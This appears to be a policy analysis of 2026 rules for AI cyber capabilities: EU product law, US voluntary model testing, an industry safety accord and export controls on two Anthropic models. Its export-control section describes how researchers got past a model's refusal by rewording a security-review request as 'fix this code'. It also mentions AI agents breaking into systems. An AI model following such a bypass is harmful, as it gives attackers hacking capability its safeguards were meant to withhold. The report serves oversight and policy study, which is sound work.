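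### Recital 55 and high-risk AI

Annex III of the AI Act lists uses that make an AI system high-risk. One such use is as a "safety component" in running critical digital infrastructure, such as data centres and cloud services, or in road traffic or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The developer of a high-risk system must manage its risks, make it accurate and robust, and design it so that people can oversee it. For infrastructure systems, the developer checks its own compliance.

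Recital 55 excludes components intended "solely for cybersecurity purposes" from the category of safety components, apparently because a safety component protects people or equipment from physical harm. People may die if the system controlling a data centre's fire alarms fails, whereas a failed intrusion detection tool leaves the alarms working and the network as exposed as it was before the tool was installed.

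The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples, excludes a system that monitors an electricity grid's network for attacks. The exclusion makes sense for a tool that only alerts security staff and runs independently of the equipment that controls the grid. An agent that can shut down or rewrite live systems does more than alert staff, and it does not run independently of that equipment.

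A water company might let an agent disconnect any machine that seems compromised. If the agent mistook an engineer's login for an attack and disconnected the computer that runs the pumps, homes would lose their water.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would probably exclude this agent from the high-risk class. Its examples of excluded systems include a honeypot, a decoy for attackers, that neutralises threats in real time. A decoy is normally kept separate from operational machines, so it is unclear whether the example covers an agent that controls the pumps. The draft also classifies systems by their intended purpose, and a vendor cannot change the class by adding human approval. An agent that acts alone would therefore fall in the same class as one that waits for an engineer's permission, although the first is more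 likely to cause an outage.

There is a good argument that the water company's agent is still high-risk. The Act defines safety components to include any whose failure endangers people or property, whatever their purpose. In July 2026, two months after the Commission published its draft, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added a paragraph to Article 6 that treats AI systems as safety components if their failure would endanger health and safety. That paragraph is binding, unlike recital 55. A vendor could reply that the new paragraph is an exception to a rule about convenience and efficiency tools and does not mention cybersecurity. The Commission has said it will adopt final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026). Those guidelines could resolve the question by limiting the exclusion to tools that only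 monitor and warn.

Even then, few agents would fall under the rules. On the Commission's reading, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), the same system is in the category only when its user is an organisation that a member state has designated as critical. The duties begin on 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly or the user is a public authority, for which the deadline is August 2030.

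### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) applies to "products with digital elements", meaning software or hardware together with any remote processing that the manufacturer provides and the product needs. Before selling such a product, every manufacturer must carry out a conformity assessment to show that it meets the legal requirements. The product's category determines how much outside scrutiny the assessment involves.

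| Category | Examples | Who checks the product |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Any product not on the Act's lists | The manufacturer |
| Important, class I | Antivirus software, security monitoring systems, network management systems, password managers | The manufacturer if it fully applies recognised standards or certification, otherwise an outside body |
| Important, class II | Firewalls, intrusion detection and prevention systems | An outside body, or a certification scheme where one is available |
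| Critical | Smartcards, smart meter gateways | A certification scheme if the Commission requires it, otherwise as for class II |

A product's "core functionality" decides its category, so a firewall sold as a firewall needs an outside assessment, but a product that merely contains one does not. Free and open-source products in either important class can avoid the outside assessment if the manufacturer publishes the technical documentation. A company selling an open-source intrusion prevention agent could therefore do its own assessment, while a rival with a closed product would need an outside one.

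Each member state appoints a notifying authority to assess, designate and monitor the outside assessors, known as notified bodies. The authority may leave the assessment of candidates to the national accreditation body. It may not sell assessments or advice itself. ENISA's *Technical Competence Requirements* (2026) describes what assessors' staff should know, including the client's products and business sector.

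The rules on notified bodies took effect on 11 June 2026. In its announcement for a March event, *Workshop on the EU Cyber Resilience Act*, European Accreditation expected enough bodies to be operating before December. On 8 September the Commission's database still listed none, according to cyberresilienceact.eu (2026), which notes that each designation takes months. Finland's cybersecurity centre warns in *Business opportunities for notified bodies under the CRA* that a shortage of assessors could keep products off the market.

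Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents since 11 September 2026, with a first warning due within 24 hours. This duty also covers products already on sale. The security requirements apply from 11 December 2027, but products already on sale by then are exempt until the manufacturer substantially changes them. The Digital Omnibus did not change these dates.

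From December 2027, national authorities will be able to order a product off the market if it breaks the requirements. The maximum fine is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### The hospital's patching agent under both laws

The AI Act's infrastructure rule does not cover an agent that patches a hospital's devices, because that part of Annex III does not include hospitals. However, the Act can also classify safety components as high-risk if they belong to products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices. Recital 55's exclusion of cybersecurity components is less of an obstacle here, because the European Commission's draft confines it to critical infrastructure and accepts that a cybersecurity component of a regulated product can be a safety component if its failure could endanger people.

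A scanner manufacturer that builds a patching agent into its own machine could have a high-risk system from 2 August 2028 if the scanner itself needs an outside assessment. A bad patch from an independent vendor's agent could also disable the scanner, but that agent would probably not be high-risk because it works on hundreds of devices from many manufacturers and is hard to describe as part of any one of them.

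The Cyber Resilience Act exempts medical devices, whose security falls under medical device law, but covers the independent vendor's agent. The agent's category is uncertain. *Proposal 15.9.2022, Cyber Resilience Act* (2022) reproduces the Commission's original draft, which put "update/patch management" in class I, but the final list does not mention it. The agent might still belong in class I as a network management system, and it would be in class II if its core function were to block intruders. A vendor could avoid a compulsory outside assessment by selling the product as a patching tool with some intrusion prevention.

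No matter who carries out the assessment, the vendor must show that the agent has no known exploitable flaws, is secure in its default settings, keeps out unauthorised users and logs relevant activity. An agent would fail if it shipped with a control panel open to the internet without a password, the mistake that exposed the hackers' agents in September 2026. The vendor must also list the agent's software components, test its security regularly and deliver security updates, normally for at least five years. When a notified body is involved, it examines the agent's technical design and how the vendor develops it and handles vulnerabilities, as set out in Springlex's *Annex VIII Conformity assessment procedures*.

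This process does not measure how many of the hospital's flaws the agent finds or how many of the agent's patches work. An agent that missed every intruder could carry the CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU requirements, as long as the agent itself was secure. A hospital could easily mistake the mark for evidence that the agent protects it well.

The Act partly addresses the risk of an agent breaking other systems, because manufacturers must minimise their products' negative impact on the availability of services that other devices or networks provide. An assessor could reasonably ask the vendor for evidence that its patches do not crash scanners. But the Act sets no acceptable failure rate and does not require trials on real devices, which would reveal the actual rate. The requirement is also about availability, so it would not clearly cover a patch that left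 a scanner running but made its measurements wrong.

EU product law does least to address the agent's potential as a weapon. The vendor must protect the agent from hijacking, limit the damage from an incident, and warn users about foreseeable misuse that could create significant risks. But the vendor does not have to find out how far an attacker could get through the hospital's network with the agent's tools and access.

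The rented model may not count as part of the product. The Act excludes cloud services designed and developed outside the manufacturer's responsibility, which probably includes a general-purpose model that the vendor reaches over the internet. The vendor must take care that components from other companies do not weaken its product's security, but the assessor may treat the model only as an outside connection. A vendor that ran the whole agent as a cloud service, with nothing installed at the hospital, might fall under the EU's rules for cloud providers instead of the Act.

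This also makes it unclear when the vendor must repeat the assessment. A software update counts as a substantial change if it alters the product's purpose in a way the manufacturer did not foresee, or if it increases the cybersecurity risk. Replacing the model with one that is much better at hacking could meet that test, but the vendor may not know about the change if the model's developer upgrades it without notice. The Commission could clarify this by stating in its guidance that a new model counts as a change to the product.

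### How performance tests could be added

The Commission can add product categories to the Act's lists without a new law, normally with at least 12 months' notice. Putting autonomous patching agents in class II would guarantee an outside assessment or certification, but the assessor would still apply the same security requirements. To require capability testing, the Commission would also have to change what the assessor measures.

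On matters that the Cyber Resilience Act covers, member states cannot add their own cybersecurity conditions for selling a product. However, they can set stricter rules for products used by organisations that NIS2, the EU's law on network security, classes as essential or important. These include most hospitals. A government could therefore require those hospitals to use only patching agents that had passed a performance test.

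Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying the security of IT products, could provide the test. The vendor writes a "security target" that lists the functions it claims for the product and the threats it says the product resists. A licensed laboratory then examines the design, tests the claimed functions and tries to defeat them, with more effort at higher levels of assurance. For a firewall, the laboratory would check that it blocks the traffic its rules forbid. The EU has its own version, EUCC. ENISA's *Find a Conformity Assessment Body* explains that national authorities notify the Commission of the bodies that certify products under EUCC.

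This measures a product's function more directly than the Cyber Resilience Act does, but only against the vendor's claims, so a vendor that makes no claim about failed patches will not be tested on them. "Protection profiles", which set common requirements for a type of product, can avoid this problem. A profile for patching agents could require an agent to repair a secret set of flaws on copies of hospital devices, and could limit how many attacks still succeed and how many devices stop working properly.

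The test would have to be much larger than a check of a firewall's rules, because an AI agent may handle the same flaw differently each time. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of patches disrupt a device, a laboratory would need about 300 independent patches without a disruption. Even a 1% rate would mean about five disrupted devices for every 500 a hospital patched. The certificate would also have to specify the model and scaffold, and to lapse when either changed, because Common Criteria certifies a particular version of a product.

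Supervised attack exercises at banks test defences under more realistic conditions. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires banks and other financial firms that the authorities select to undergo one at least every three years. Testers study the criminals and states likely to target the firm, then spend at least 12 weeks attacking its live systems without telling most of its security staff. A small control team inside the firm can stop the exercise. The financial authority approves the scope and confirms at the end that the firm met the rules, but there is no pass mark. Afterwards, attackers and defenders review the attack together, and the firm writes a plan to fix its weaknesses.

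The law also requires testers to have relevant expertise, accreditation or a formal code of conduct, and professional indemnity insurance. An AI testing law could adopt the insurance requirement directly.

This kind of exercise could show whether a defensive agent notices a patient, skilled intruder, which a laboratory test of individual repairs cannot. But it tests a whole organisation, so an alert employee may contribute more to a good result than the agent does. Testers could estimate the agent's contribution by replaying the same attack on a copy of the network with the agent switched off. Hospitals would need to run the whole exercise on a copy, because a mistake on a live network could interrupt treatment.

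Common Criteria is a better starting point than attack exercises for a compulsory test before sale, because a laboratory can run the same trials on competing products and the results can apply to every hospital that buys one. The Cyber Resilience Act already lets the Commission accept suitable certificates in place of a notified body's assessment. Attack exercises suit large hospital groups that have installed an agent and need to know whether it works alongside their staff.

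## The US executive order of June 2026 and its voluntary tests

The US federal government also tests AI models for hacking ability, but it relies on developers to provide them voluntarily. Unlike the European Commission, it has no general power to demand access to a model and fine a company that refuses.

### CAISI's agreements with developers

CAISI, the testing centre at the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reached its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reports. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

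Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. The agreements also allow tests in classified facilities, and experts from other agencies may take part. CAISI's access therefore resembles AISI's in Britain, and it also depends on developers' goodwill.

After Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April, White House officials weighed a formal government role in vetting all new models, according to a New York Times report cited in Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Some wanted the government to see new models first but not to block their release.

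### From 90 days to 30

President Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May. The draft invited developers to give the government access to their strongest hacking models for up to 90 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners". Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed the draft in full. Trump postponed the order hours before the announcement. According to CyberScoop, he told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and worried about competition with China.

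Accounts differ on why Trump changed his mind. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Politico, lists Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks among the order's opponents and OpenAI as a supporter. Gizmodo reports that Sacks told Trump companies were already cooperating, that reviews could slow them down, and that a voluntary scheme might one day become compulsory. Other reports say he changed it because the leading chief executives could not attend the signing.

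*This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports that Trump approved a new version on the night of 1 June, once he felt enough of the industry accepted a 30-day window. He signed it the next day without a ceremony. Fortune (2026) reported that the White House said it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models".

The May draft was already voluntary, and its clause ruling out compulsory licensing is word for word the one Trump signed. The main change was the length of access. The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* later described a mandatory 90-day review becoming a voluntary 30-day one, which the texts do not support.

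Thirty days is probably enough to run the tests, since it includes about 21 working days and the EU's Code of Practice suggests 20 for most outside evaluations. But it is a short time to repair the flaws a new model finds. The patch for MONAI Label alone took more than ten weeks. Defenders may get longer, because the 30 days end when trusted partners receive the model, and the order does not say how soon after that it may be released to the public.

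### Section 3, clause by clause

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, deals with testing. It gave the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to create a classified test and a voluntary framework for access to models. The Department of War acts through the National Security Agency, which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's classified networks. Homeland Security acts through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. NIST has only a consulting role, and the order does not mention CAISI, even though CAISI has agreements with the main developers.

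Clause (a) directs the departments to develop a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order does not specify whether the benchmark measures finding flaws, writing exploits or completing a whole attack, or how large a token budget each model gets. The token budget alone could determine the result, as it could in AISI's tests. A developer that does not know the NSA's token budget cannot tell from its own tests whether its model will reach the threshold. The departments may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

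The NSA's director makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and others. The wording leaves some doubt about whether the director only sets the threshold or also rules on each model. Mingyan Liu takes it to mean both in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The order provides no appeal, and under section 5 it creates no rights enforceable in court.

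Under clause (b), the framework should let developers ask whether a model under development counts as covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help choose the trusted partners that will receive it early. Letting developers ask partly solves the circularity of a threshold based on ability, but the order places no obligations on a company that never asks.

Suppose a company asks in September whether its model is covered, and the NSA's director decides that it is. The company gives the government access on 1 October, passes the model to a group of banks and power companies on 31 October, and releases it to the public in December. If government testers discover in the first week that the model can take over a well-defended network, the government can start protecting its own systems, warn the company and ask it to wait, but the order gives the government no power to stop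 either release.

The order's only criteria for choosing trusted partners are promoting secure innovation and strengthening the security of critical infrastructure. Section 2 separately directs the Department of Homeland Security to help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities use covered models where appropriate. This could give a small hospital a powerful tool for finding its own security flaws, but the order does not require anyone to test whether the tool's patches are safe for medical devices.

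Under clause (c), nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause does not stop the government from restricting a model under another law, and section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls, which led Anthropic to suspend two models worldwide.

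### Whether the president could require tests

A president would need a statute that allows compulsory testing, and Ball and Frazier (2026) argue in *Kicking the Tires* that no existing statute clearly does. They wrote on 5 May, before the draft order leaked. Of the three laws they consider, they quickly dismiss the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Communications Act of 1934, because using either to review American companies' models would require interpretations that courts would probably reject.

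Ball and Frazier discuss the Defense Production Act of 1950 at greater length, because President Biden relied on it in 2023 to require AI testing, in an order that Trump rescinded in 2025. Title I of the Act lets the president make companies accept and prioritise contracts needed for national defence. Title III provides for loans and grants to increase the production of critical goods. Ball and Frazier doubt that the Act covers vetting a commercial model with little connection to a specific defence effort. Title VII lets the government gather information from companies, including by inspecting their books, records and property, but it is usually used to find weak points in supply chains. They conclude that none of these powers clearly covers forcing a company to disclose a model.

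This argument is stronger against compulsory testing than against compulsory reporting. A company's existing test results are business records, so demanding them would look much more like the inquiries that Title VII allows than demanding an unreleased model with its safeguards off would. Ball and Frazier acknowledge that the administration had not yet explained its view of the law. Their shortlist omits export controls, which the government turned to five weeks later, although a power to restrict a model is different from a power to test one.

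Ball and Frazier proposed that CAISI run voluntary tests in the two or three weeks before a model's general release. If CAISI found that a model endangered critical systems, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency could use an existing emergency fund to help governments and companies prepare, provided its director judged that a significant incident was imminent. Developers would have a reason to take part, since a company that skipped the test would look reckless if attackers then misused its model. The June order is also voluntary, but it relies on a classified benchmark and the head of an intelligence agency, whereas Ball and Frazier wanted a civilian body to use publicly disclosed evaluations.

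### The August framework

The White House said on 3 August that the framework was complete. The next day it briefed a group of companies that included Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia, according to the AI Now Institute. Officials told them that the text would stay private. Reports conflict on whether any of the companies had seen it before the briefing. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) says that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Semafor reported on the morning of the briefing that the companies had yet to see any details.

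Public knowledge of the framework comes from leaks. People briefed on it told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that it defines a covered model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework does not clearly define the last two conditions.

The first condition excludes open-weight models, including the Chinese models closest to the American frontier. Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for them. CAISI can still test open-weight models, as it did with Kimi K3 in July, but only the developer can give defenders a head start, by delaying the release of the weights.

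During the 30 days, the government would keep a model in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it. These precautions are sensible after the break-ins of 2026. The framework would also limit employees' access to the model. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, interprets this limit as applying to the developer's own staff. If she is right, the rule would reduce the danger from a company's internal use of an untested model, but a company that volunteered would lose up to a month's use of its best system.

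Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible, so that the government tests roughly what customers will get. AISI's different results for two versions of Mythos Preview support this approach. But testing this late leaves a company less time to change the model if the results are bad.

### The lawsuit over the text

The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, asked four agencies for the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal records, with some exemptions. It sued on 1 September. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) also asks who takes part, how the government chooses trusted partners and what legal authority the framework rests on. It expressly does not ask for the classified benchmark or threshold.

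*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reported in mid-September that the government had handed over 132 pages, but described the framework as only "very partly" revealed. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. It did so despite an agreement reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

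Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the index of withheld records that the government had to supply. The framework is seven pages long and dated 31 July. The government cited only a draft executive order from 24 May to explain its legal authority, and it is withholding that draft too. The other 28 records are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a covered model.

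The earliest of these messages is dated 25 June, so the government was already approving partners five weeks before it finished the framework. According to that message, the names come from confidential customer lists submitted to the National Cyber Director's office. This suggests that trusted partners are largely developers' existing customers. An organisation that is not a customer, such as a small open-source project, may have no way to be considered.

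The government is withholding the framework partly under the national security exemption, which covers only properly classified information. Yet in August a White House official had defended not publishing it by saying, "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them." Either the official spoke imprecisely or the government classified some of the text later. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the exemptions as of 6 November.

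### How much needs to be secret

There are good reasons to keep the benchmark secret. A developer could train a model on published tasks and get a score that is a poor measure of the model's real ability. Publishing the benchmark could also help attackers. If it covered office networks but not industrial machinery, they would know which dangerous ability the government had not tested.

These reasons do not justify keeping the whole framework secret. DARPA published the scoring rules for its contest but hid the flaws that the systems had to find. The government could likewise disclose which models the framework covers, who tests them, how long a review takes and how a company applies. The Next Web points out that such facts would reveal little to an attacker, and that the administration has not publicly made the security argument for secrecy.

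Thieves could use a list of trusted partners to learn which organisations hold a powerful unreleased model, and some of those organisations may be easier to break into than the developer. This risk justifies withholding the partners' names, at least until the model is public, but not the criteria for choosing them.

Protect Democracy's main objection is that the programme lacks accountability, because Congress cannot oversee a programme whose terms it has not seen and a company that is refused early access cannot find out why. Safety researchers complain that outside evaluators, who published a detailed analysis after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, cannot know whether the government's review looks for similar behaviour. The NSA's secret benchmark may also contain ordinary mistakes, like the unsolvable puzzle that AISI once ran, and few people outside the agencies could notice them.

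The other objection is that secrecy favours established companies. On 9 September, 28 groups, including the free-market Americans for Prosperity and the consumer group Public Citizen, asked Trump to publish the framework. They warned that sharing the rules only with the largest companies could entrench those companies' models, but accepted that parts of the framework may have to stay confidential (Americans for Responsible Innovation et al., 2026). Semafor reports a related concern in the industry that companies the White House did not brief may stay out of the review because they know too little about it.

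It is unclear how much smaller developers lose by being left out. Most do not have a model that would qualify, and Nolan notes that exclusion could spare them regulatory obstacles. They would lose most if customers came to prefer models that appeared to have government approval. Publishing the scope of the review and how to apply would reduce that disadvantage without revealing any of the test.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the scheme is voluntary "in name only", and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also calls it de facto licensing. Neither version of the order requires a licence, but a company that has just seen the government restrict a competitor's models may not feel free to refuse a request for early access.

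### Liu's proposal for independent assessors

Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch errors. She proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres to assess the models. These laboratories, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, do long-term technical work for the government. The NSA would still write the benchmark, a centre would evaluate the model against it, and government agencies would make the final decision. The government already approves cloud services similarly, with outside assessors checking a service before agencies authorise it.

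The centres have secure facilities and staff, and they do not depend on money from AI developers because their contracts restrict outside work. The European Commission will have trouble finding experienced assessors with that independence. Liu accepts that another assessor would add time and cost, but considers both manageable. Time could still be a problem if the assessment had to fit into the same 30 days.

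The proposal makes assessors independent of developers but not of the government. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, sponsors several of the centres Liu names. If one of these centres thought the NSA had set the threshold badly, it would have to criticise its own sponsor in a classified report that the sponsor could ignore. Requiring the centre to send its findings to the congressional intelligence committees as well would make a disagreement harder to suppress.

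Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. An electricity company might qualify because it runs a grid, and an open-source project because hospitals depend on its software. This would give newcomers a way to gain access without revealing who already has it. Neither change would affect a developer that chose not to submit its model.

### The September accord and its auditors

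On 29 September, Trump and six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) signed a separate accord on the safety of what the administration calls "super intelligence". The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign.

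*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the accord has no legal force, although Trump has called it "morally binding". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* says that the White House was considering making it legally binding. On 15 October, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, adopted a charter that gave it until mid-February 2027 to decide how the government should handle the technology. The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting.

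The accord originally had no dates, but on 3 December the task force and the companies agreed on the ones Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| What each company has promised | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Say publicly how and when it will introduce technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
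| Adopt minimum standards for these controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have independent board members meet and check that it is keeping to the accord | 31 January 2027 |

The White House says the auditor's task is to "monitor model safety". The companies' own controls are meant to ensure that models do not access computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. That wording fits the break-ins of 2026 well, but it concerns a model's behaviour more than its maximum hacking ability. An auditor could read a company's policies and confirm that a monitoring team exists without ever testing a model on a cyber range. The auditor may also start work a month before any minimum standards exist.

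Each company hires its own auditor, so it will presumably pay for the audit. It could choose a laboratory that already depends on it for business, a conflict of interest that Liu's research centres would avoid. The schedule sets no date for finishing the audit, so a company could meet the December deadline just by signing a contract.

Companies face no penalty for missing a deadline, according to Faisal (2026) in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. In October the task force's leaders warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", but the accord gives them no way to enforce this, so a company that has no auditor on 1 January can keep releasing models.

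## US export controls on two Anthropic models in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national use two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic switched both off for every customer that evening. The department relied on export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. No federal law required the models to pass a test of hacking ability, and the department has published no test result to justify the order.

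### Three days on sale

Until then, AI companies had themselves chosen who got early access to their strongest hacking models. Anthropic did this through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI through a similar programme called Daybreak. On 9 June Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive work. Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking. Both had the same underlying ability, so only the safeguards kept the public from using Fable 5 as a hacking tool.

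Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat those safeguards, and that none had found a "universal jailbreak", a technique that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's account, the government explicitly approved the release.

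On 11 June, Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, warned Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that its researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The White House asked the NSA to help review the problem. WIRED's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026) reports that the NSA believed someone could remove the safeguards.

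The two sides disagree about what happened the next day. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused (Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026)). A senior White House official told Politico that the administration imposed the controls only after hours of pleading with Anthropic to cooperate (*Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026)).

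People close to Anthropic say that officials called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down and did not describe the threat. One told Fox Business that Anthropic never refused to fix anything (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Both accounts may be partly true. Anthropic argued that day that the bypass was minor and that other models could do the same, and officials may have taken this argument as a refusal.

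The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by 10 p.m. the models were offline. Some observers suspected retaliation, because Anthropic was already suing the Pentagon in a dispute over autonomous weapons. Sacks denied any connection and accused Anthropic of inconsistency, since it had asked for regulation of Mythos. Anthropic says it wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent statutory process.

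### How an export order reached American users

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for certain exports. The department often sends such letters to chip companies about particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The letter to Anthropic instead covered all foreign nationals worldwide.

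Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China or Russia.

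The order affected people in the United States through the "deemed export" rule, which treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national there as an export. It therefore also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Because Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and the letter warned of criminal and civil penalties (Fortune, 2026), the company cut off access for all users.

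According to a US official's account in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Amodei phoned Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that night after realising that the letter meant taking the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

The legal basis is doubtful. Users of Fable 5 send text to Anthropic's servers and get text back, but never receive the model. The department said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely in this way is not an export. Mayer Brown adds that Congress is considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department does not already have that power.

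A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. On 18 June, four House members from both parties asked whether the department had followed the public notice process that the 2018 Act requires for emerging technologies (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

### What the evidence could show

Amazon's report is the only evidence that outsiders have described in detail. Anthropic sent it to Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, and asked for her opinion. Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* gives her account. The researchers gave Fable 5 open-source programs with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. When they asked it to review the code for security issues, it refused. They then asked it to "fix this code" and, through several manual steps,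 turned its output into scripts for testing the patches.

Anthropic repeated the work with other models, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker ones, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one flaw. All eight other models that Anthropic tried could do this too, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5.

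This is good evidence that Amazon's demonstration gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about the bypass itself, because results on easy flaws don't show what the same technique would achieve on hard ones. Officials told Fox Business that the bypass gave access to Mythos's full hacking abilities. An assessor could check this by collecting flaws that Mythos 5 can find and weaker models cannot, then asking Fable 5 to "fix" the code that contains them. If Fable 5 found most of the flaws, the officials would be right. Anthropic's account does not include such a test.

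The government says it ran its own tests, but it has not released the results. The House members asked for the technical evaluations and for the results of any tests on competing models. An official had told Axios that other models were not a threat because they fell below the level set by Mythos, but the government had not said publicly how it measured that level.

The bypass also does not explain why the order covered Mythos 5, whose users already had access to its hacking abilities. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* offers a possible reason, a suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says the White House did not raise this when the two discussed the bypass.

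### What changed before the controls ended

On 26 June Lutnick wrote that appropriate safeguards were now in place for some organisations to use Mythos 5. His letter removed the licence requirement for the organisations named in an annex and for their foreign employees (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). According to Albergotti and Smith's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), the annex listed more than 100 US institutions. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

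By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also interrupts harmless programming work more often. Moussouris had predicted this tradeoff, arguing that nobody could block such requests without making the model worse for defenders.

A US official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA rejected Anthropic's first changes as inadequate and that agency heads gradually approved the later ones. Anthropic says that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agrees that both are "extraordinarily strong". CAISI could have thought the old safeguards were strong and still wanted this gap closed. Another developer cannot learn from either statement how many attacks its own safeguards would have to stop.

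The settlement covered much more than the bypass. Lutnick wrote in his final letter that Anthropic had agreed to report malicious activity and to work with the government on releases of future models (The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*). Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards. The export controls gave officials no right to test a model, but Anthropic had good reason to agree to more testing while its main product was offline.

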